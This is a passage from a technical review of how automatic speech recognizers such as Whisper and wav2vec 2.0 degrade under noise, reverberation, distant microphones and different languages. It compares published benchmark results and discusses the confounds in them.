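Meta fine-tuned all four English wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints in Speech Robust Bench on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so every transcript they learned from was an audiobook passage. Even the Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 models closest in size differ in many other ways. The degradation figures are averages over six kinds of perturbation, in percentage points, calculated from the appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper.

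| | wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 317 million | 244 million |
| Transcribed training speech | 960 hours of audiobooks, plus machine transcripts of other audiobooks | 680,000 hours of web audio |
| Untranscribed training speech | 60,000 hours of audiobooks | None |
| Text output | One letter or blank per frame (CTC) | Text decoder |
| Average degradation, LibriSpeech | 12.6 | 9.2 |
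| Average degradation, TED talks | 17.0 | 8.8 |

Whisper small degraded less despite being the smaller model. Its text decoder could explain that, and so could its 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

A fair comparison of the two designs would train models of the same size on the same transcribed speech, with the same perturbations added to the audio. It would also give both the same help from language models and test them on the same files with the same text normalization. Nobody seems to have done all of this for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

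Training settings also affect accuracy, which can obscure the benefit of altering the training recordings. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) reports that Whisper base reached a WER of 27.13% on Pashto when the training recordings included changes of speed and added noise. Without these alterations, but under the same settings, its WER was 34.38%, which is 7.25 points higher. Another run without alterations used a higher learning rate, larger batches and a different numerical precision, and reached 28.63%. Comparing only that run with the first would put the benefit of the alterations at 1.50 points.

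### Model size

Shah and colleagues fitted a line to their models' results and found that models with more parameters tended to degrade less. Comparisons within a family are better evidence, because the models share a design and most of their training. The table gives the same LibriSpeech averages for three families, including HuBERT, a close relative of wav2vec 2.0 that Meta also fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. The last column leaves out audio processing (gain, filtering and resampling), which degraded the small Whisper models far more than anything else did.

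| Checkpoint | Parameters (millions) | Average degradation | Without audio processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 26.2 | 17.8 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 19.8 | 11.1 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 95 | 23.8 | 22.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| HuBERT large | 317 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
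| HuBERT extra-large | 964 | 13.2 | 12.2 |

The Whisper rows are the strongest evidence that size helps, since the first four models learned from the same recordings. Large-v2 also had longer training and SpecAugment, so its lead over medium may not be due to size alone. For ordinary noise and reverberation, going from tiny to small removes 12.3 points of degradation, while going from small to large-v2, another sixfold increase in parameters, removes only 2.7.

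In contrast, HuBERT's extra-large version degraded more than its large version, despite having three times the parameters. This was also true on the TED talks (16.0 against 14.0).

Roughly tripling the parameters reduced average degradation by 54% for Whisper (base to small) but by only 21% for wav2vec 2.0 (base to large). Both wav2vec 2.0 models were trained only on LibriSpeech. Increasing a model's size may improve its robustness more when its training audio covers varied conditions, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one pair of models in each family.

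### Hours of training audio

In the regression by Shah and colleagues, hours of training audio had only a minor influence on robustness. They conclude that small models are less robust even when trained on large collections. The Whisper rows above support this, but the regression gives little evidence about whether more hours help a model of a given size.

The paper lists training hours for 19 English models. Nine are Whisper models trained on 563,000 or 680,000 hours each, and the other ten were trained on 85,000 or fewer. Among the models with 680,000 hours, average degradation on LibriSpeech ranges from 3.5 points for Whisper large-v2 to 26.2 for Whisper tiny. A line fitted to degradation against training hours passes through the middle of that range, so the results for the tiny and base models obscure much of whatever effect the extra audio had on the large ones.

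The training hours for the two models are also not directly comparable, because Whisper's are transcribed and wav2vec 2.0's are mostly untranscribed audio from pre-training. Every English wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint was trained on the same 960 hours of transcribed audio.

Three wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints each have 317 million parameters but were trained differently. The one pre-trained on LibriSpeech alone degraded by 18.9 points on average. The "robust" checkpoint, pre-trained on 63,000 hours that include noisy telephone speech, degraded by 13.6. That 5.3-point improvement is about as large as the 4.9-point difference between wav2vec 2.0 base and large. The self-trained checkpoint, with 60,000 hours of audiobooks and no noisy speech, degraded slightly less, by 12.6. Its self-training may have made up for the lack of noisy audio, so the three checkpoints don't show how much the variety of the extra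 recordings mattered.

*Noise-Robust AV-ASR Using Visual Features Both in the Whisper Encoder and Decoder* (2026) found that more fine-tuning data helped more than a larger model. It tested versions of Whisper that also use video of the talker, on clean speech and on speech in babble at −5 to 5 dB. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 433 to 1,929 hours lowered the medium version's average WER by 19%. At 1,929 hours, the medium version's WER was 8.5% lower than that of the small version (4.08% against 4.46%), which has about half as many parameters. The fine-tuning data was transcribed speech, which may explain why adding more helped so much.

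### CTC and text decoders

Shah and colleagues also grouped the models by how they produce text. Models with a CTC layer, like wav2vec 2.0, degraded more under ordinary perturbations than transducers or models with a text decoder, like Whisper, though they did best under noise designed to fool a recognizer. But the CTC group consists largely of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, so this comparison has the same fine-tuning confound.

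NVIDIA's Parakeet models separate the two better, since they come with either a CTC layer or a transducer at the same size.

| Model | Perturbed LibriSpeech | Accented speech | Meetings, room microphone | Dinner parties, room microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet 1.1B, CTC | 5.4 | 5.6 | 31.6 | 53.4 |
| Parakeet 1.1B, transducer | 4.0 | 3.8 | 35.9 | 55.9 |
| Parakeet 0.6B, CTC | 6.7 | 5.8 | 34.5 | 56.6 |
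| Parakeet 0.6B, transducer | 6.1 | 5.1 | 37.0 | 60.5 |

The transducers degraded slightly less on perturbed audiobooks and accents, while the CTC versions degraded slightly less on meetings and dinner parties, where they were also ahead on the close microphones. The differences are a few points at most. The larger CTC Parakeet degraded less than half as much on perturbed LibriSpeech as self-trained wav2vec 2.0. Both models have a CTC layer, so that layer can't be the main cause of wav2vec 2.0's weakness.

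SpeechT5 has a text decoder, like Whisper, but lacks varied training data. It learned from 960 hours of speech, as wav2vec 2.0 base did. Although SpeechT5 is the larger model, its average degradation on LibriSpeech was 44.7 points, against 23.8 for wav2vec 2.0 base. On meetings recorded across the room, SpeechT5's WER was 304.3 points above its clean LibriSpeech score, presumably because the decoder inserted long stretches of text. The increase for wav2vec 2.0 base on the same recordings was 66.0 points.

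Whisper's training audio is the more likely source of its robustness. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have included music, film soundtracks and speech from many kinds of rooms. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not released the data.

### Continued pre-training on classroom audio

wav2vec 2.0 can learn from new conditions without transcripts, because its first training stage needs only sound. An engineer can take a released checkpoint, run that stage again on recordings from the place where people will use the recognizer, and then fine-tune on a few transcribed hours. This is called continued pre-training.

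Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2024), in *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0*, continued wav2vec 2.0's pre-training on 5,235 hours of untranscribed recordings from American maths lessons for fourth and fifth graders. They then fine-tuned it with six transcribed lessons, about five hours in total, holding out each lesson in turn for testing. They repeated the fine-tuning with six lessons from other schools, which the pre-training had not covered. They also fine-tuned the English-only Whisper small on the same transcribed lessons, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons of the two families.

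Some wav2vec 2.0 results come from pairing the recognizer with a separate language model that helps choose likely word sequences. Attia and colleagues trained theirs on the transcripts of 1,660 classrooms.

| Recognizer | Maths lessons | Maths lessons, with language model | Other schools | Other schools, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, pre-trained only on classroom audio | 47.3% | 30.3% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
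| wav2vec 2.0 "robust", fine-tuned | 35.1% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 31.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 "robust", continued pre-training, fine-tuned | 25.0% | 17.7% | 31.0% | 26.5% |
| Whisper small, as released | 24.5% | – | 30.2% | – |
| Whisper small, fine-tuned | 19.1% | – | 28.5% | – |

Continued pre-training lowered the error rate in every comparison, by 5 to 10 points. Pre-training on classroom audio alone worked less well than the original pre-training, which used at least 12 times as much audio. On the maths lessons, without a language model, the error rate was 22.5% for a checkpoint pre-trained only on audiobooks and then given continued pre-training, and 47.3% for the one pre-trained only on classroom audio.

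Attia and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 with continued pre-training is more robust than Whisper, but this depends on the language model. Without it, fine-tuned Whisper did better on both sets of lessons. Adding it put wav2vec 2.0 ahead by 1.4 points on the maths lessons and 2.0 on the others, but the language model had learned from classroom transcripts that Whisper never received.

wav2vec 2.0's lead also comes from one recording in each set. Each recognizer did better on three of the six maths lessons and three of the six others. In one noisy maths lesson, where the children worked while the teacher walked around, Whisper had a WER of 27.0% and wav2vec 2.0 17.6%. Whisper mixed background voices into the transcript and at one point wrote "the" 206 times in a row. Without that lesson, the averages are 17.6% for Whisper and 17.7% for wav2vec 2.0. In the noisiest class from the other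 schools, Whisper had a WER of 55.8% and wav2vec 2.0 41.5%. Without that class, Whisper is again slightly ahead (23.1% against 23.5%). The two were about equal in most classrooms, but wav2vec 2.0 was much better in the two where children's voices drowned out the talker.

One maths lesson was recorded with a distant microphone, whereas all the transcribed training lessons were recorded with close ones. On that lesson, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 54.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 27.2% with continued pre-training, while fine-tuned Whisper had a WER of 28.4%. The untranscribed recordings used for continued pre-training came from several angles and microphones, so they probably included distant speech.

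The six maths lessons came from the same collection as the untranscribed audio, and Attia and colleagues don't describe removing them before pre-training. If the model was pre-trained on these test recordings, its gain on the maths lessons is somewhat inflated. The gains of 5.0 to 5.4 points on the other schools don't have this problem.

### Noise training for Whisper in Javanese and Sundanese

Whisper has no training stage that uses untranscribed audio, so engineers adapt it with transcribed recordings, to which they can add noise. Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) did this in *ASR Under Noise* for Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages that Whisper nominally supports. Without adaptation, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 74.6% on clean Javanese speech and 78.9% on clean Sundanese speech.

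Researchers fine-tuned four Whisper models on about 60 hours of read speech per language, using either the clean recordings, the same recordings with SpecAugment, or copies with added background sounds such as sirens, traffic and chatter. The SNR of the test recordings ranged from 20 dB down to −20 dB, where the noise has 100 times the power of the speech. The table shows the WER of large-v3.

| SNR | Sundanese, clean training | Sundanese, noise training | Javanese, clean training | Javanese, noise training |
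|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.7% | 4.1% | 21.1% | 22.5% |
| 10 dB | 4.9% | 5.1% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| 0 dB | 12.8% | 9.3% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| −5 dB | 32.8% | 17.2% | 62.9% | 48.4% |
| −10 dB | 79.1% | 32.2% | 98.3% | 68.5% |
| −15 dB | 100.5% | 51.0% | 122.7% | 123.8% |
| −20 dB | 107.3% | 65.1% | 119.1% | 219.1% |

Noise training cut the average error for Sundanese from 79.91% to 41.37% over the four levels from −20 to −5 dB. The same average for Javanese rose from 100.76% to 114.95%, but almost all of that rise came from −20 dB, and noise training helped Javanese at −10, −5 and 0 dB. At −20 dB the noise-trained Javanese model scored 219.1%. A recognizer that wrote nothing would score 100%, so the model was writing many words that nobody had spoken. Training on examples where the speech is barely audible but the transcript is complete may encourage this, although the Sundanese model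 was trained the same way and did not do it.

At SNRs of 10 dB and above, noise training raised or lowered WER by at most about 1 point. It helped only when the noise was at least roughly as loud as the speech, and it raised WER on clean speech by 0.4 points for Sundanese and 1.4 for Javanese. For Javanese large-v3 at the low SNRs, SpecAugment, which adds no recorded noise, worked better than noise training, with an average WER of 88.48%.

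Adapting Whisper to the language lowered its WER far more than adapting it to noise. Averaged over the tests from 0 to 20 dB, fine-tuning on clean Sundanese lowered the WER of large-v3 from 83.62% to 6.60%, and noise training lowered it further to 5.88%. Very small amounts of speech may not be enough, though. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), fine-tuning on 10 hours or less per language raised Whisper's WER above the released model's 29.7%.

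### Whether the gains carry over

A recognizer trained on traffic noise may have learned to cope with noise in general, or only with traffic. Pranida and colleagues tested on eight kinds of sound that they had left out of training, so their gains don't depend on training and testing with the same recordings. But the training set included similar sounds, such as white noise, which resembles the pink noise used in testing, and crowd babble, which resembles the sound of public spaces.

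Varied training noise seems to help. *SimClass* (2025) trained a wav2vec 2.0 classroom model on speech mixed with different noises. Adding car, traffic and air-conditioning noise to adult babble gave notably better results than babble alone, even though cars and traffic are not typical classroom sounds.

Moving from a close microphone to a distant one is a larger change. For *LOTUSDIS*, Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues (2025) recorded Thai conversations with several microphones at once, placed 12 centimetres to 10 metres from the talkers. They fine-tuned a Thai version of Whisper large-v3 on different selections of these recordings.

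| Fine-tuning data | WER, close microphones | WER, distant microphones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| One close microphone | 20.8% | 79.5% |
| One close microphone, with SpecAugment | 21.4% | 67.2% |
| One close microphone, with simulated room sound | 20.2% | 65.4% |
| One distant microphone (3 m) | 28.0% | 54.9% |
| All microphones | 21.6% | 49.5% |

Fine-tuning on close speech nearly halved the errors on close speech but barely reduced those on distant speech. Training with simulated room sound closed about half of the gap to the model trained on real distant recordings (14.2 of 30.0 points), with no loss of accuracy on the close microphones. SpecAugment closed almost as much, 12.4 points, although it does not simulate rooms. This is the clearest evidence here that training on one kind of alteration can help with another. Software that removes reverberation before recognition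 raised the error rate on distant speech from 49.5% to 56.1% for the model trained on all microphones.

In *Mega-ASR*, the most ambitious training on simulated sound, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR further on 2.4 million altered clips. The clips covered seven effects, including noise, distance, echo, distortion and dropped audio, as well as 54 combinations of two to five effects. They discarded clips with a WER above 70%, because these made training unstable.

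This training lowered Qwen3-ASR's average WER on three public sets of noisy and distant speech from 7.93% to 6.70%. Whisper large-v3 scored 10.72%, so most of Qwen3-ASR's final lead of 4.02 points predated the training, when it was already 2.79 points ahead. Xie and colleagues used results on one of the three sets at 0 dB to help choose how to distribute severity across the training clips, which probably makes the final score on that set look too good.

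The gains varied by condition on Xie and colleagues' own test of recordings made in real places. WER fell from 10.40% to 8.62% with echo and from 4.16% to 2.59% with dropped audio. It rose slightly for distant speech (2.23% to 2.35%) and electronic distortion (1.54% to 1.71%), although the training had covered both. WER on clean speech also rose a little, from 6.25% to 7.44% on recordings from the European Parliament. To avoid this, they added a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model and altered ones to the new model, which brought WER on the parliamentary recordings back to 6.26%.

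None of these studies trained a recognizer on one perturbation, such as background noise, and tested it on an unrelated one, such as a change of speed. They therefore don't show that noise training makes a recognizer robust in general.

### The language spoken

About 438,000 of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio are English speech with English transcripts, while the other 96 languages share 117,000 hours of transcribed speech. Shah and colleagues applied their perturbations to audiobooks in several languages, which shows how this imbalance affects robustness. The table gives the average degradation, in points, over audio processing, everyday noise, white noise, special effects and room acoustics. Canary is an NVIDIA recognizer, and MMS is a multilingual model of nearly a billion parameters that Meta built on the wav2vec 2.0 design.

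| Recognizer | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Whisper base | 22.1 | 38.3 | 51.9 |
| Canary | 8.0 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| MMS | 10.4 | 22.0 | 13.8 |

Every model degraded least in English. Whisper degraded most in French, while Canary and MMS degraded most in Spanish. Because the worst language varies by model, the differences must come at least partly from what each model learned, not only from how hard each language is to recognize through noise. Whisper large-v2 and Whisper base both degraded about 2.3 times as much in French as in English. A larger model narrows the language gap in points but doesn't remove it.

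Models sometimes held up better in other languages than in English. Room acoustics raised large-v2's error rate by 2.0 points in Spanish and 3.0 in English, although everyday noise raised it by 7.4 in Spanish and only 2.0 in English. Contrary to the overall pattern, Katkov and colleagues found that larger models held up better in Italian and German than in English.

The Spanish tests also included a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on Spanish speech instead of LibriSpeech. It was pre-trained on 53 languages, and its WER on clean Spanish was 6.8%, close to Whisper large-v2's 5.8%. Perturbations added 20.6 points on average, three times the increase for Whisper, and room acoustics added 26.3. LibriSpeech fine-tuning is therefore not the only reason that wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints are fragile, though this model is also much smaller than Whisper large-v2.

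Average scores can mislead here too. Canary had the lowest WER on clean Spanish, 3.2%, but the worst overall degradation score, 120.3, because of a single category, accented speech. Its WER there rose by 205 points, which became almost 700 after the division by difficulty. Without that category, its average would be about 24, the second best of the six Spanish models after Whisper large-v2.

Tay and colleagues tested seven recognizers, none of them based on wav2vec 2.0, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Their benchmark, WildASR, applies the same perturbations to read sentences and natural conversations in all four languages. They conclude that robustness in one language or condition doesn't reliably carry over to another. The table shows how many points reverberation added on the read sentences.

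| Recognizer | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Scribe V1 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.7 | 2.0 | 35.3 | 31.4 |
| Nova 2 | 24.9 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 24.3 |

(The Korean figure for Qwen2-Audio is the difference between its two error rates, because the difference printed in the paper doesn't match them.)

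The English column shows word error rates and the others show character error rates, because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. The size of the increase in English therefore can't be compared with the others, but the ranking of the recognizers within each column can.

The models' ranking varies less across the four languages than Tay and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The two Gemini models are at or near the top in all four, and Whisper is in the middle. The exception that best supports their conclusion is Qwen2-Audio, which was second best in Chinese but worst in Japanese and Korean, where reverberation added more than 30 points.

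Error rates changed much more on conversations than on read sentences. In one test, Tay and colleagues cut three to five short gaps into each recording and filled them with steady noise, for a total of 0.6 to 2 seconds, without covering any speech. Averaged over the seven recognizers, this raised the error rate on read sentences by 2.5 to 6.8 points. On conversations it raised the error rate by 10.3 points in Chinese, 67.7 in English, 118.9 in Japanese and 121.0 in Korean. One or two recognizers that kept inserting text through the gaps could account for most of these average increases. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 3.8% on the clean read sentences and 61.2% on conversations with noise gaps.

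Training data probably explains much of the difference between languages. On Chinese with regional accents, Qwen2-Audio had a character error rate of 7.5%, while the other six models ranged from 37.9% to 62.5%, with Whisper large-v3 at 51.0%. Tay and colleagues attribute Qwen2-Audio's lead to broader coverage of Chinese in its training data. On accented English, Qwen2-Audio was the worst of the seven, with a word error rate of 6.8% compared with 4.1% for Whisper.

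## Whether simulated tests predict errors on real recordings

A simulated test can help people by predicting how many words a recognizer will get wrong in a real bar, kitchen or meeting room. Even if it can't predict that number, ranking the recognizers in the right order is enough for choosing between them.

Predicting a recognizer's error rate is much harder than predicting how recognizers will rank. The simulated room has to change speech as a real room would, and the voices, distances and noises have to resemble those of the real place. The sound also has to reach the recognizer through similar equipment and software. The recognizer must not have learned the test recordings during training, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Flaws in all of these can still leave the ranking correct if they affect every recognizer about equally.

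Public test recordings make the last requirement hard to meet. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, checked 11 models from the Open ASR Leaderboard for signs that they had learned the test sets. They silenced names and numbers in the audio to see whether models would write them anyway, and looked for models that repeated known mistakes in the reference transcripts. Most models showed such signs on at least one of four checks. These signs largely disappeared when a generic computer voice read the same content, which suggests that the models had been responding to features of the original recordings.

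### New speech in simulated rooms

FFASR, which Saini and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids this problem with new speech. Its 15 talkers each read 80 English sentences in an echo-free chamber. One person listened to all 1,200 recordings and discarded 311 because of mispronunciations, stumbles or defects, leaving 889. The test audio stays private, so developers submit their models to Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, and the company runs them and publishes the scores. The leaderboard doesn't accept commercial services that run only on their owners' computers, because testing them would mean sending them the audio.

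The software simulates each sentence being spoken in one of 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, offices, classrooms and restaurants, with one or two sources of noise. It solves the wave equation up to 2,000 Hz and uses a ray-based method above that. The talker is 4 metres from the microphone on average and at most 13.8 metres away. The average reverberation time is 0.6 seconds. The software also adds the faint hiss of a small device and removes sound below 70 Hz, which such devices barely pick up.

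Saini and colleagues measure the SNR of each finished mixture and sort the mixtures into three bands, discarding any that fall between bands. These bands, the clean recordings, three moving-talker conditions and two versions of an office make up nine conditions with 15,637 clips in total. The table summarizes the error rates of the top 15 of the 24 systems then on the leaderboard.

| Condition | Clips | Mean WER | Lowest | Highest |
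|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no room or noise | 889 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| High SNR (14 dB or more) | 1,746 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Mid SNR (8 to 12 dB) | 1,938 | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Low SNR (−2 to 6 dB) | 1,647 | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |
| Moving talker, high SNR | 1,808 | 11.5% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Moving talker, mid SNR | 1,816 | 23.2% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| Moving talker, low SNR | 1,793 | 43.5% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
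| Office, measured room responses | 2,000 | 29.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| Office, simulated room responses | 2,000 | 27.7% | 18.6% | 42.6% |

The 15 systems were within 1.6 points of each other close to the microphone but almost 29 points apart at low SNR. Compressed models, such as smaller versions of Whisper trained to imitate the original, kept up on clean speech but fell furthest behind in the noisiest condition. Saini and colleagues suspect that compression reduces robustness before it reduces accuracy on clean speech, although better training might have prevented this.

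Whisper base and Whisper tiny were not among the 15. Their error rates at low SNR were 117% and 137%, although both score below 10% on ordinary clean tests. Most of the errors were insertions: the models repeated phrases or invented sentences where there was only noise or very quiet sound. Insertions are more likely on this test than on LibriSpeech because its clips average 12.6 seconds, and a moving-talker scene contains about 6 seconds of speech in 15 seconds of audio.

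The office pair changes one acoustic factor at a time, as Saini and colleagues describe, but this is less true of the other conditions. The step from close speech to the high-SNR band adds a room, distance, noise and device hiss at once. Every talker speaks at 60 dB, and the program measures the SNR only at the microphone, so a mixture is more likely to land in the low band if the talker is far away. Distant speech is also more reverberant, so some of the 31-point rise from the high to the low band may come from distance and reverberation rather than noise.

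### One office, measured and simulated

The main check on the simulator compares measured and simulated room responses from the same office. The measured set has 44 responses, covering six microphone positions and three room arrangements. The reverberation time was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture, and 0.3 with sound-absorbing panels. The researchers simulated the same 44 responses in software and applied both sets to the same speech.

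The 15 leading systems had an average error rate of 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. Ignoring its direction, the difference was 1.7 points per system on average. The systems also kept nearly the same order. The standard deviation across systems was 6.7 points in the measured office and 6.9 in the simulated one, and that of the differences was 1.2. From these one can calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores:

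$$r = \frac{6.7^2 + 6.9^2 - 1.2^2}{2 \times 6.7 \times 6.9} \approx 0.98$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated score predicts the measured one perfectly after a constant shift and rescaling. This is strong evidence that the simulator can replace measured responses when ranking good recognizers in that office.

The measured office was 1.3 points harder than the simulated one on average (95% interval 0.7 to 1.9 points), though Saini and colleagues describe the average difference as roughly zero. The interval reflects only the variation between recognizers, so testing more of them would narrow it without showing whether the difference holds in other rooms.

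The gap reached 12.7 points for the fragile systems. It ranged only from −2.5 to 2.8 points for the 15 leading systems, so the largest gap must come from one of the other nine. Saini and colleagues explain that fragile systems turn small differences between the two sets of responses into large differences in errors. A recognizer that loops could easily do this, since a few extra loops add many errors. Simulated scores are therefore least reliable for the recognizers that perform worst on them.

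Testing in a single office with three reverberation times can show that the method works under good conditions, but not how the simulator performs in a tiled kitchen, a stairwell or a crowded bar. Still, a bad result in the office would have been damaging. The engineers could also check the office's shape and materials. In the earlier comparison by Götz and colleagues, the 3D models included individual bricks and pieces of furniture, and the researchers measured the acoustic properties of the wall absorbers in a laboratory tube. A room that exists only in software has no real room to match, so the question is whether its dimensions and materials are typical of real rooms.

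The measured office condition combines speech from the echo-free chamber with responses from a real room, so it is not a recording of people talking in an office either. Software adds the microphone hiss in both versions. The comparison therefore tests only the simulation's room response.

It also doesn't show that simpler simulators are reliable, and these matched measured rooms less closely in the tests by Götz and colleagues. Saini and colleagues cite research in which training on more accurate room responses, instead of image-source ones, lowered the median WER on measured test data by up to 38%. Agreement within 1.7 points for their simulator is little evidence that simulations with box-shaped rooms or a one-line echo would do as well.

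Seven of the eight researchers behind FFASR work for Treble Technologies, which sells the simulator and benefits if customers believe that simulation can replace measurement. The eighth works for Hugging Face. Keeping the test audio private helps keep models from memorizing it but makes the result harder for outsiders to check. An independent team could repeat the comparison in other rooms with its own speech.

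### What simulations usually leave out

Simulated tests differ in how much of a real recording they reproduce. FFASR includes more than most:

| Feature of real recordings | In FFASR? |
|---|---|
| Reverberation and noise together | Yes |
| Microphone hiss and weak low frequencies | Yes |
| A talker who moves | Yes, in three conditions |
| Talkers who change their voices in noise | No |
| Several people talking at once | No, but planned |
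| Unplanned speech with hesitations | No, the talkers read sentences |
| Several microphones working together | No, but planned |
| Noise suppression, automatic volume control and speech detection | No |
| Clipping, lossy coding and lost packets | No, and the software limits peaks to prevent clipping |

#### People speak differently in noise

People raise their voices in noisy places without meaning to, which researchers call the Lombard effect. *Vocal plasticity in harbour seal pups*, a study of seals that also summarizes human measurements, puts the start of the effect at about 43 dB of background noise. The seal study adds that the voice then rises by about 0.65 dB for every further decibel of noise, so that for noise level $N$ and a quiet speaking level $L_0$ the voice level is

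$$L = L_0 + 0.65\,(N - 43.3)$$

If the noise rises from 50 to 70 dB, the SNR falls by only 7 dB, not 20. Adding noise at a real bar's level to speech at a quiet room's level would therefore make the test much too hard. Setting the SNR directly avoids that mistake, but very low SNRs should be rarer in conversation than you would expect from the noise level alone.

In noise, people also speak more slowly and at a higher pitch, and their first two formants shift, according to *Spectro-temporal vs. spectral features to predict the lombard gain in Mandarin Chinese*. *Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language* reports that vowels lengthen more in the babble of several talkers than in white noise, and that the changes are larger when people talk to a partner than when they speak alone. In an experiment with 21 people, *Neural dynamics and acoustic adaptations during the Lombard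 effect* found that voices got louder in 80 dB of noise and returned to normal after a few minutes of rest.

These changes help listeners even when the SNR stays the same. *Using fuzzy string matching for automated assessment of listener transcripts* describes an experiment by Bosker and Cooke in which 35 Dutch listeners heard sentences in speech-shaped noise at −5 dB. Half of the sentences came from talkers who had heard loud noise while speaking. The listeners understood those better, partly because a raised voice has relatively more energy at high frequencies. The rise in pitch doesn't seem to help.

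The effect could help or hurt recognizers. Stronger high frequencies should make an "f" or an "s" easier to pick out of the noise, but a raised voice is less like the calm reading used to fine-tune the English wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints. FFASR can't show which influence is greater, because its talkers read in a silent chamber and the software plays every voice at the same level.

#### Movement and other talkers

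In FFASR's moving conditions, the room response changes continuously as the talker follows a path through the room. Movement added 1.3 points to the average error rate at high SNR, 2.7 at mid SNR and 2.2 at low SNR. Saini and colleagues had expected the effect to grow with the noise. They suggest that heavy noise already causes most of the errors movement would cause, while at high SNR there are few errors to add. At every noise level, movement had a small effect compared with the noise, so tests without movement probably don't miss much. The researchers still call these conditions a beta version, though, and a person who turns away from the microphone or talks while walking out of the room might be harder to transcribe.

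Overlapping talkers are a bigger omission. Speech Technology's report on the launch, *Treble Technologies and Hugging Face Benchmark ASR Models*, lists competing speech among the test's conditions, but Saini and colleagues describe a single talker with noise sources and leave input with several speakers for later. A test with one voice can't reveal differences in how well systems write down who said what, and these could be large in meetings. *A Unified and Reproducible Experimentation Framework for Speech Understanding* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for this task on the AMI meeting recordings of 17.3% for a system with a separate program for working out who speaks when, and 36.8% for one that did everything in a single model.

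#### The software before the recognizer

On a phone or in a video call, other programs process the sound before it reaches the recognizer. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on English messages whispered by one person and measured a WER of 10.1%. The WER rose to 51.4% when a speech detector first removed apparent silence, because the detector discarded much of the whispering. In other settings, the same kind of detector effectively reduces the text that Whisper invents.

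Commercial dictation services differ in similar ways. On messages read in a quiet room, Zoom's service and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had WERs of 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, the WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's service left words out. Mansoor and colleagues can't tell whether its model or its speech detection was responsible. A test that feeds files directly to a model would miss any errors caused by speech detection. Most of their English results come from a single reader, but they also tested whispered speech from 107 people, and the four systems that left out far more words than the others were the same in both cases.

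Real recordings also combine faults. A speakerphone call can have reverberation, background speech, noise suppression and lost packets at once, and one fault can worsen the effect of another, as happened with noise and reverberation in the Flemish wav2vec 2.0 tests.

### Recordings from real rooms

The usual public reference collections for distant speech are the AMI meetings, the CHiME-6 dinner parties and VOiCES. Speech Robust Bench includes the first two. In VOiCES, loudspeakers play LibriSpeech recordings in furnished rooms, sometimes with babble or television sound, and microphones around the room record the sound.

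VOiCES uses real rooms, noise and microphones, but its speech is played through a loudspeaker, so it lacks the raised voices and interruptions of live conversation. Because the original recordings are available, researchers could run them through a simulation of each room and compare the transcripts with those from the real room, sentence by sentence. This would test more of the simulation than FFASR's office does, because the noise and microphones in VOiCES are real.

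Mansoor and colleagues used VOiCES as a real-room test, with 100 recordings in each of four conditions: clean, distant, distant with babble and distant with television. They didn't compare these recordings with simulated copies.

*BERSting at the Screams* (2025) compares recognizers on a newer collection of real phone recordings, some of them of emotional or shouted speech. Some phones were near the talker and others were farther away, including in another room. Over the whole collection, wav2vec 2.0 base had a word error rate of 76.2% but a character error rate of 35.3%, so many of its errors were probably misspellings.

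The table compares the points that distance added in real recordings with the points that simulated rooms added.

| Test | Recognizer | Added WER |
|---|---|---|
| Real: dinner parties (CHiME-6), close to distant microphone | Whisper large-v2 | 27.0 |
| Real: Thai conversations (LOTUSDIS), close to distant microphones | Thai version of Whisper large-v3 | 44.6 |
| Real: phone recordings (BERSting), near the body to another room | Whisper medium, English-only | 21 |
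| Real: the same phone recordings | wav2vec 2.0 base | 28 |
| Simulated: echo and room acoustics on audiobooks | Whisper large-v2 | 3.0 |
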